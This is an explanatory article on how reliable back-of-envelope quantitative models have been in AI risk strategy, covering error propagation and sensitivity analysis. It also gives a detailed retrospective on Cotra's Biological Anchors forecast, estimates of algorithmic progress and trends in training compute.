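# How reliable back-of-envelope quantitative models have been in AI risk strategy

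## How a back-of-envelope model works and how its errors spread

A back-of-envelope model is a calculation with few inputs, many of them guesses, that gives a rough answer to a question nobody can look up. It is also called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was good at estimating from almost no data. The classroom example is estimating how many piano tuners work in Chicago. Plus Magazine starts from 33,750 tunings a year, supposes that a tuner does 20 a week for 50 weeks, and divides to get about 34 tuners. That figure is not reliable as an exact count, but the true number very likely lies between 10 and 100, and anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate.

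A sceptic can check an estimate of the number of piano tuners by counting them. People who plan for AI risk want to know when AI will reach a given level, how fast it will improve once it does AI research, and how likely a catastrophe is, but they have no past cases to count. The study of extreme risks in general has the same problem. The most severe catastrophes have never happened, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out, so records of past events cannot supply a frequency.

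The case for calculating anyway is that decisions can't be put off. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had to give warnings without large statistical trials, and argues that planners must work with rough expert probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, defends its work in AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* on the ground that "the alternative to modeling is vibes". An explicit calculation has an advantage over a hunch because critics can identify the exact number they dispute, but it can also make a guess look like a measurement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that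 nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested two of the field's most influential models.

### Four common forms

The best-known calculations in AI strategy mostly take one of four forms, or combine several. The simplest is a race to a threshold. The modeller picks the amount of some resource that would be enough for the milestone in question, works out how far today's AI falls short, and divides the gap by the growth rate:

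T = G / r

Here T is the number of years, G the gap and r the yearly growth. The resource is usually computing power, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total over a training run measures the size of the run. These totals are huge, so modellers state gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Many also use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. If it lets a developer match an old result with a tenth of the operations, a run of 10^26 FLOP has the same effective compute as a 10^27 FLOP run using the old methods.

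Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report models a race of this kind, with most of its thresholds taken from estimates of the brain's computing power. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, or 0.6 to 0.78 orders of magnitude. A gap of six orders of magnitude closes in ten years at the slower rate and in just under eight at the faster. At fourfold growth, doubling the threshold adds only half a year, but raising it a thousandfold adds five years. Errors that large are plausible because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude.

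A trend curve needs no theory of what AI requires. The modeller takes a measure of performance, fits a curve to its history and extends the curve. If the measure H doubles every d months, its value after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is today's value. The measure that forecasters now use most in this way is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation group METR, which introduced it, found that the horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, going from one hour to 256 hours, or about six working weeks, takes eight doublings and therefore 56 months. Now let each doubling take 10 per cent less time than the one before. The same climb takes 40 months, and after 70 months the formula gives an infinite horizon. Growth of this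 kind, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking, is superexponential. Early on the two curves are hard to tell apart, since the second doubling arrives after 14 months on one and 13.3 on the other.

In a feedback loop, the level already reached affects the speed of further progress. A compact version is

dA/dt = k × A^p

in which A is the level of AI, the left side is the speed at which A rises, k sets the starting speed and p sets the strength of the feedback. With p equal to 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises; above 1 it climbs, and the curve runs off to infinity at a finite date. Small differences in p have large effects. Starting from A = 1 with k = 1 per year, a millionfold rise takes about 14 years at p = 1. It takes 7.5 years at p = 1.1 and 30 at p = 0.9. Modellers use loops like this to study takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing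 part of the work of AI research, or of the economy, to far exceeding people at it.

The last form is a chain of multiplied probabilities. The modeller breaks an event into steps that must all happen, estimates the chance of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is the best-known back-of-envelope model in the field. It multiplies the probabilities of six steps. If each step had a probability of 80 per cent, the result would be 26 per cent. It would fall to 12 per cent if each probability were 70 per cent, and rise to 53 per cent if each were 90 per cent.

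Models that use the same formula can still give very different answers. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that influenza research would start a global pandemic. Both multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it would then escape control, but the results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

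### Wrong numbers and wrong forms

A parameter is a number that goes into a model, such as the growth rate r. A structural assumption is a choice about the model's form, such as keeping r constant. Modellers usually express their doubts as ranges on the parameters, and those ranges capture little of the error that comes from a wrong structural assumption.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, effective compute must rise by 8 orders of magnitude to reach a threshold. It grows by 1 order of magnitude a year, 0.7 from larger training runs and 0.3 from better algorithms, so it reaches the threshold in 8 years. The modeller is unsure of the inputs and gives each a range: 5 to 11 for the gap, 0.6 to 0.8 for the growth from training runs, and 0.1 to 0.5 for the growth from algorithms. The estimate is then 3.8 years (5 / 1.3) with every input at its fast end and 15.7 years (11 / 0.7) with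 every input at its slow end.

But suppose spending hits a ceiling after four years, and the yearly growth of training runs drops from 0.7 to 0.2 orders of magnitude. On the central inputs, the first four years close half the gap, and the remaining 4 orders of magnitude take another eight years at 0.5 a year, for a total of 12 years. At the slow end of the ranges, the total becomes 31 years, which no combination of inputs in the original model can produce. The ranges covered uncertainty about the size of the growth rate, but the error was in assuming that the rate would stay constant. Widening the ranges to include the later dates would not fix this. With constant growth, the model reaches the threshold in 12 years only if the rate is 0.67 a year from the start, so an observer who saw 1.0 a year for four years would reject the 12-year estimate even though it was correct.

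Philosophers of science call the problem structural model error. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) says that when a model has it, "no set of parameter values will suffice to perfect the model". The paper uses an imaginary fish pond to show how large the resulting errors can get. A modeller predicts each week's fish population from the previous week's, using a short formula that differs from the true law by at most 0.005 in one step, on a scale from 0 to 1. Frigg and colleagues ran the formula and the true law forward from the same 1,024 nearby starting values. The two sets of forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they had almost nothing in common, and the modeller was giving high probability to populations that did not occur.

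How far the result generalises is in dispute. The philosopher Eric Winsberg and co-authors have argued in several papers that it does not support the broad conclusions, and Frigg and Smith (2022) reject their criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*. The dispute matters less for AI strategy than it looks, because the pond formula is chaotic, whereas most AI models are smooth curves on which a tiny mistake of form stays tiny for a good while. But the plausible mistakes of form in this field are large, such as missing a ceiling on spending. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous critic titotal disagreed with the *AI 2027* forecast's parameter estimates and also called the model's basic structure "highly questionable".

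Plain slips can spoil a model whose numbers and form are both sensible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, collected evidence on how often they occur: audits of spreadsheets in real use found errors in something like 88 per cent, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws in roughly 11 per cent of statistical results. Their larger argument is that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the probability a planner actually needs is

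P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion but has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were flawed, the overall risk is about one in a million. Estimates of AI catastrophe tend to be far larger than one in a billion, and allowing for possible flaws can raise or lower them. If an argument yields 5 per cent and has even odds of being sound, a reader who would otherwise have said 20 per cent should end at 12.5 per cent, and one who would have said 1 per cent should end at 3 per cent.

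### How errors combine

If a model multiplies three inputs and each is double its true value, the answer is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times too high. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each input is equally likely to be double or half its true value, independently of the others, all three errors go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and the answer is off by a factor of 8. The rest of the time, one error cancels another and the answer is off by a factor of 2.

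The typical size of the combined error can be calculated with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The variances of independent quantities add, and *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* applies this rule to guesses of this kind. If each error is one doubling, up or down, its variance is 1. Three independent errors then have a combined variance of 3, so the typical error is the square root of 3, or about 1.73 doublings, which is a factor of about 3.3.

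That partial cancelling is a good reason to trust a Fermi estimate a little more than its worst input, but it depends on the errors being independent. If one coin toss decides the direction of all three errors, the answer is off by a factor of 8 every time. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the typical combined error is a factor of 5.5. The difference grows with the number of inputs. Ten independent errors of a factor of 2 typically combine to a factor of 9, while ten in the same direction combine to a factor of 1,024.

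Errors in AI forecasts can easily fall in the same direction, because one person or a small group usually chooses all the inputs. Someone who thinks present methods are close to human ability will tend to set a low threshold and also to expect fast algorithmic progress. Both choices make the forecast date earlier, and if the underlying belief is wrong, both will be wrong in the same direction. Caution can also bias several inputs at once. Beard and colleagues note that Hellman, who estimated the chance of nuclear war by multiplying four probabilities, openly selected evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist". In the six-step chain above, a modeller who lowers every step from 80 to 70 per cent ends with less than half the risk, even though each change seems reasonable on its own.

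### Sensitivity analysis, step by step

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the answer changes. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, separate the question of how uncertain the answer is from the question of which inputs that uncertainty comes from. Modellers often treat these as one question, but a thorough analysis covers both.

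It begins with a list of every input. Those in the summary table are easy to find, but others are in the code or in a sentence of the text, such as a cap on growth, a starting date, or a success rate of 50 per cent where 80 would have been as reasonable. The eight-year model above has three visible inputs and at least two hidden ones, the present level of effective compute and the steadiness of growth. Making the list often reveals mistakes too. The AI Futures Project reports that one of its median dates for a superhuman coder, an AI far better and cheaper than human coders, moved from August 2027 to November 2029 when it addressed the bugs and weak points that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified. Even a complete list of inputs leaves out any factor that nobody thought to put in the model.

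Next, the analyst moves each input across its plausible range while holding the others at their central values, and ranks the inputs by how much each one changes the output. The results for the eight-year model follow.

| Input | Central value | Range | Answer in years | Swing in years | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, in orders of magnitude | 8 | 5 to 11 | 5.0 to 11.0 | 6.0 | 72% |
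| Algorithmic progress, per year | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 6.7 to 10.0 | 3.3 | 21% |
| Growth of training runs, per year | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 7.3 to 8.9 | 1.6 | 5% |

A tornado plot shows the swings as bars, with the longest on top, so a reader can see which number is most worth arguing about. The plot depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and a range can be far from the truth. In a set of slides, Saltelli gives the example of the safety model for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository, which combined 286 smaller models and relied on water seeping only slowly through the rock. New evidence then suggested that one input, the permeability of the rock, might have to be raised by four orders of magnitude. Analysts can also make ranges too narrow on purpose. Saltelli and colleagues cite warnings that analysts "massage" the ranges until the answer falls somewhere comfortable.

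Another weakness of varying one input at a time is that it never tests two unusual values together. Every answer in the table falls between 5 and 11 years, but the same input ranges allow answers from 3.8 to 15.7 years. The share of possible combinations left untested grows quickly with the number of inputs, and Saltelli and colleagues calculate that it exceeds 99.75 per cent with ten. In their review of 280 highly cited papers, 42 per cent of the sensitivity analyses used this method, although few of the models were simple enough to justify it.

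A Monte Carlo simulation fills much of that gap. The computer runs the model many times, drawing every input at random from its range each time, and the analyst looks at the spread of answers. If each value within a range is equally likely and the draws are independent, 90 per cent of the runs of the eight-year model land between about 5 and 12 years. Most simple simulations draw each input separately, which assumes that errors in the inputs tend to cancel, though they may not when a single author chose every input. If all three inputs move together, from the fast ends of their ranges to the slow ends, the 90 per cent range widens to roughly 4 to 15 years. The analyst would not discover this by adding runs, which only makes the spread smoother.

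The analyst can then split the variance among the inputs by calculating how much of it would disappear if each one were known exactly. The last column of the table gives these shares for independent draws. They sum to 98 per cent, and the other 2 per cent comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A planner with money for research would spend it on the gap, which has the largest share. But the shares depend on the modeller's stated uncertainty about each input. If the modeller narrows the range for the gap from 5–11 to 7–9 without any new evidence, its share falls from 72 per cent to 23 per cent, while the share for algorithmic progress rises to 61 per cent and algorithmic progress appears to be the input that matters most.

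These steps leave the form of the model unchanged, so the analyst has to repeat them with a different structure. The ceiling on spending raised the estimate from 8 years to 12. If AI instead speeds up its own development, so that the growth rate itself rises by 15 per cent each year, the same central inputs give 5.6 years. If the milestone depends on a discovery that more computing power does not bring closer, the formula cannot give a date. The difference between these answers is often the most informative result.

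Averaging the structures does not give a sound probability distribution, as Thompson and Smith (2019) explain in *Escape from model-land*. A parameter has a range that one can sample, but there are uncountably many possible structures, and the handful a modeller tries is not a fair sample of them. When nobody can test forecasts against outcomes in time, they recommend that experts state explicitly how far they trust the model. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gave the global temperature in 2100 only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside the climate models' 90 per cent interval. Large teams had checked those models against long records of weather and climate. A three-input forecast of AI progress has had no such testing, so its 90 per cent range deserves even less trust.

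## Dating advanced AI from estimates of the brain's computing power

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to work out when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), is the standard example of a race to a threshold. It put the median date for transformative AI (TAI) near 2050. Cotra pictures TAI as AI that raises world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. The report was widely influential. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a 2023 survey in which only people's own reasoning ranked above Cotra's report as a source for such dates.

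The world economy is not growing at 30 per cent, so nobody can yet tell whether the predicted date is right. But several years of data are now available for most of the inputs.

### The computing requirement

Cotra first asked how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could measure that, so she looked for reference points in biology, the "anchors" of the title. She based six hypotheses on them, gave each a probability, and reserved the remaining 10 per cent for the chance that all six were too low.

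| Hypothesis | Probability | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 |
| Short horizon | 20% | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes |
| Genome | 10% | A similar network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes |
| Medium horizon | 30% | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days |
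| Long horizon | 15% | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years |
| Evolution | 10% | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons |
| None of these | 10% | A requirement above evolution's, and no transformative AI this century |

The three horizon hypotheses hold 65 per cent of the probability and share one formula:

C = F × H × N

C is the total training computation in FLOP. F is the model's computation per second of experience, which Cotra centred on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. H, the horizon, is the number of seconds of experience the model needs to get each useful piece of feedback. N is the number of those pieces needed for training, and it grows a little more slowly than the size of the network. A customer-service model can learn from almost every word it produces, so its horizon is very short. A model that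 must learn how to pick up new skills over several months may get feedback only at the end. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The median training requirement rises from about 10^31 FLOP with her short horizon setting to about 10^38 with her long one.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are simpler multiplications. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" by her own account, mainly because AI models need far more data than children do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on roughly 100 lifetimes of reading. For the evolution anchor, she took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal. About 10^21 nematodes, each performing 10^4 FLOP a second for 10^16 seconds, perform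 10^41 FLOP in total.

She then adjusted her estimates using an economic argument. If about 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore set the probability of any smaller requirement to about zero and lowered the probability of requirements up to 10^27 FLOP.

### From a requirement to a date

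The date depends on when someone can afford the required computation, which in turn depends on how fast hardware gets cheaper, how fast developers raise their spending on a single run, and how fast algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* explains that in Cotra's model, algorithmic progress runs out after about 45 years and hardware gains after about 50, and from then on spending grows only as fast as GDP. The model gives an even chance that the computation is affordable by about 2052, or by about 2090 if only the evolution anchor is used.

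*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an early critique, pointed out that Cotra put most of her effort into estimating the 2020 requirement, whose distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending.

### How the inputs fared

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, revisited the forecast. It drew on John Crox's 2025 *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which put measurements from the research group Epoch AI into a takeoff model that Tom Davidson had developed from Cotra's. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

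Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of hardware, though they ignored the increasing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed to be 30 per cent a year against a measured 200 per cent, or a yearly factor of 1.3 against a factor of 3. Dividing the assumed total growth of 3.6-fold a year by 1.3 gives an assumed growth in raw computing power of about 2.8-fold a year, while the measured growth was about 3.6-fold. (This measured figure matches the assumed total only by coincidence.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in total growth.

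The other measurements are less settled, and a forecaster can be roughly right about a growth rate but wrong about the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with those of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. It found her figure for the most expensive training run of 2025 much higher than the estimates available when the paper appeared.

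A simplified reconstruction shows what the growth error does to the date. Alexander describes the distance to cover as 12 orders of magnitude, which leads from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35. If growth is steady, the time needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor:

12 / log(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years

12 / log(10.7) = 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years

Counting from 2020, the first answer is about 2042 and the second is about 2032. Cotra's median was a decade later than 2042 because she assumed that growth would slow and put some probability on far larger requirements, both of which this calculation leaves out. Correcting only algorithmic progress shortens the first answer from about 22 years to 13, and correcting only raw computing power shortens it to 18.

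Changing the requirement by a factor of ten shifts the date by only 1.8 years at the slower growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and by one year at the faster rate of 10.7-fold. Alexander concludes that the dispute over anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the medium-horizon estimate alone gives nearly the same date. That is true of the median, but the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a difference of 12.6 years at the slower rate and 6.8 years at the faster. The faster rate puts 10^31 FLOP within reach around 2028 and 10^38 around 2035, and a planner would prepare quite differently for those two dates.

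Crox's exercise gives a second reason to doubt that one number explains the miss. Alexander reports that Davidson's model points to 2030 once it has Epoch's numbers. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, however, the new growth rates alone move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement as well moves it to late 2028, so about half of the correction came from the requirement. The average over three scenarios is 2030. Crox cut the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 after judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. With only that change, the model gives 2032. Crox calls the growth update uncontroversial and the requirement update debatable.

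It is still unknown whether Cotra's own requirement was right. Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI has passed tasks that take people seconds and was close to a full day's work by early 2026. But those measurements describe the tasks that a finished system completes, while Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can complete tasks of several hours, so the measurements do not settle which hypothesis is correct. The lifetime anchor has fared worst. At the measured growth rate, effective compute passed the anchor's median of about 10^27 FLOP around the start of 2024, and no transformative AI followed.

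### The source of the low figure

Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research" into her estimate of algorithmic progress and had spent the least time on it of the model's four main components. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the earliest of them. The newest needed about 44 times less than AlexNet, which means the computation required halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

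She then adjusted the figure towards slower progress, because image classification has a clean benchmark that many researchers can work on directly, while nobody can optimise for transformative AI until somebody has built it. Her rate of 30 per cent a year amounts to a halving about every 2.6 years. She expected many readers to want a different adjustment, and said that some would adjust towards faster progress.

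On a logarithmic scale, more than two thirds of the error came from her source's estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.7-fold a year, and the rest from her downward adjustment of it. If she had used the estimate unadjusted and kept her 2.8-fold a year for raw computing power, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take 18 years to close, compared with 21.6 years on her adjusted figure and 13 at the measured rate. Alexander attributes the source's low estimate to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found the easy improvements, whereas later work showed that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

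### The critics of the time

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist came closest to identifying the fault, though almost in passing. Nostalgebraist mainly objected that Cotra's whole model depended on assuming that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue, since even a very wasteful method eventually becomes affordable if hardware gets cheap enough. Nostalgebraist added that readers should trust the forecast of algorithmic progress even less, because Cotra had based this input, her least-studied, on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander judges that nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model depended on one or two guesses, but picked the wrong guess as the main example.

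Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for price and algorithms as fixed values instead of distributions that change over time. With two more years of data, he also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. The simplified example can be rerun with a range for algorithmic progress. The older studies that Cotra mentions imply halving times of 13 to 36 months, or factors of 1.9 down to 1.3 a year. With raw computing power growing 2.8-fold a year, the gap closes in 17 years at the fastest of these rates and 22 at the slowest. That five-year difference is as large as the effect of making the requirement a thousand times bigger, so a sensitivity analysis would have shown that algorithmic progress was an important input. The range would still not have included the actual rate, because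 the measured factor of 3 is higher than anything in the literature Cotra had.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the method. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. If deep learning would pay off only in the 2050s, he argued, researchers would look for something quicker and probably find it first. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answered that most of his critique was aimed at assumptions that Cotra explicitly does not make. On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a new paradigm, since scaling has mostly kept working and nothing has replaced deep learning. He looks much closer on the date, because by Alexander's account current expectations range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

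The superforecasters seem to have distrusted the method for the opposite reason, that it predicts transformative AI too early. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their inputs into Cotra's model and got about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75 per cent. Their inputs cannot explain this difference, so they must have rejected Cotra's estimate of the computing power required or her reasoning from it to a date.

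Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, from April 2022, questioned whether enough computing power would by itself produce transformative AI. Lin doubted, first, that the architectures of 2022 would necessarily scale up to general intelligence. Second, she argued that evolution sets an upper limit on the computing power needed only if researchers can specify a space of designs that contains a capable one and search it efficiently, which nobody knew how to do. The first doubt looks weaker now that deep learning has kept improving with scale, though only a transformative system could refute it. The second remains untested because nobody has come close to trying to repeat evolution.

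The exact number for evolution matters much less. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated it from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and reached upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, against Cotra's 10^41. Even the lower figure changes the date from the evolution anchor by little more than a year at her growth rate. They made no progress on the harder objection that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, which takes computation Cotra left out.

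Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the report as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. The report's late limit still looks reasonable, but its early limit does not, because the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as the median expectation of early 2026.

### How much credit the model deserves

Alexander argues that Cotra was mostly right to expect progress to be smooth, measurable and driven by computing power. He thinks her model would have looked prescient six years later if two of its growth rates had been corrected. Critics replied in 2026 that this gives the model too much credit.

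They first argue that estimating what advanced AI requires was always the hard part, and that later forecasters who kept Cotra's framework replaced her biological estimates with their own. The history of Crox's update supports this argument, because the requirement in Davidson's model had to fall by almost four orders of magnitude to produce the dates that Alexander finds plausible.

The critics also deny that averaging the anchors made the result sounder. Averaging helps when several noisy methods measure the same thing, but not when a method has no connection to the answer, which is how they see the sum over nematodes. A forecast doesn't become trustworthy just because its implausible extremes cancel out. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* records that the economist David Roodman had criticised the draft's "ecumenical" approach as early as April 2020. The objection is fair, but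 it applies most to the extreme anchors. The medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the largest weight, depends on the brain and on measured trends in machine learning, not on nematodes.

The third point concerns reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering a question. The critics think these models represent the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted, because they produced large gains without the usual growth in training runs. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Alexander thinks the shift was too small to show on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. The one available estimate supports him. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, or about a year of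 growth at the measured rate. However, they based this on a few benchmarks, and developers have since pushed the technique much further.

Some readers suspected that Cotra had settled on her answer in advance because of social pressure, and would have adjusted something else if her figure for algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one relevant study, and that rounding its figure up would still have produced a date much too late. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

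### Whether threefold a year is stable

If algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error, the figure that replaced Cotra's needs the same scrutiny. It at first appears well supported. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models. Epoch AI finds that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3.

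The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three numbers describe different things. The first is about the cost of training a model, and the second is an executive's guess. The third comes from the price of running a model, which fell five- to tenfold a year for a given benchmark score. The paper gets 3 by restricting the data to open models and dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware.

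Uncertainty within each method is also large. Anson Ho collected the published estimates for Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found that their error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues gives the familiar threefold figure, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64. Parker Whitfill has argued that this paper may overstate the growth rate by up to a factor of nine, because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Ho's own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

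Some of the spread comes from a shortage of data. Researchers often pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and fit a line through them, sometimes with only a handful of points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of one such case. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that monthly difference over a year gives an improvement by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

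MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers learn to match a capability that already exists. Forecasts of the frontier should not use that rate, because developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models, an option unavailable to whoever reaches a capability level first. The 60-fold figure also depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels.

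Experiments point to slower algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues credit to algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Published estimates for other improvements raised the total by less than another factor of ten, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

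The researchers found much of the missing gain when they varied the scale of their experiments. They compared the transformer, which today's language models use, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training runs, their measurements imply a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of data, and the value of both changes depends on scale. The extrapolation is long, since the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 figure refers to about 10^22.

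The next table repeats the simplified example, using the measured 3.6-fold growth in raw computing power in every row and varying only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Factor per year | Years to close 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 18 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7 | 15 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated experiments | 2.1 | 14 |
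| Ho and colleagues, language models | 3 | 12 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, all training | 10 | 8 |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 | 5 |

Researchers also disagree about what the number measures. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a model released six years after GPT-2 would be a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that architectures have changed nearly enough to explain that, and suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 after comparing models and public datasets from 2019 with those from 2025.

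Because efficiency gains depend on scale, a yearly rate has no meaning without a reference point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

Cotra's framework multiplies computing power by a separate factor for algorithms, as if each could grow without the other. A simplified calculation shows the error that would result if algorithmic efficiency instead depended on computing power. The 63 per cent figure for annual efficiency growth covers a period in which training compute grew about 4.1-fold a year, so efficiency rose roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.35. If compute grew only twofold a year, efficiency would then grow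 by only about 27 per cent a year, even with as much research as before, and a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 30 years to close. A forecaster who lowered the growth of compute but left algorithmic progress at 63 per cent would calculate 23 years.

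## Extending trends in computing power and spending

The simplest forecasts in AI strategy just extend the trend in computing power, because analysts can count chips and look up their prices. Cotra's inputs for spending and hardware proved much more accurate than her input for algorithms.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) fitted a trend in training compute to fifteen well-known results. Where a paper gave enough detail, the analysts multiplied the operations per training example by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 FLOP.) The analysts aimed only to be right within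 a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a quantity that had grown 300,000-fold. In the fitted trend, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

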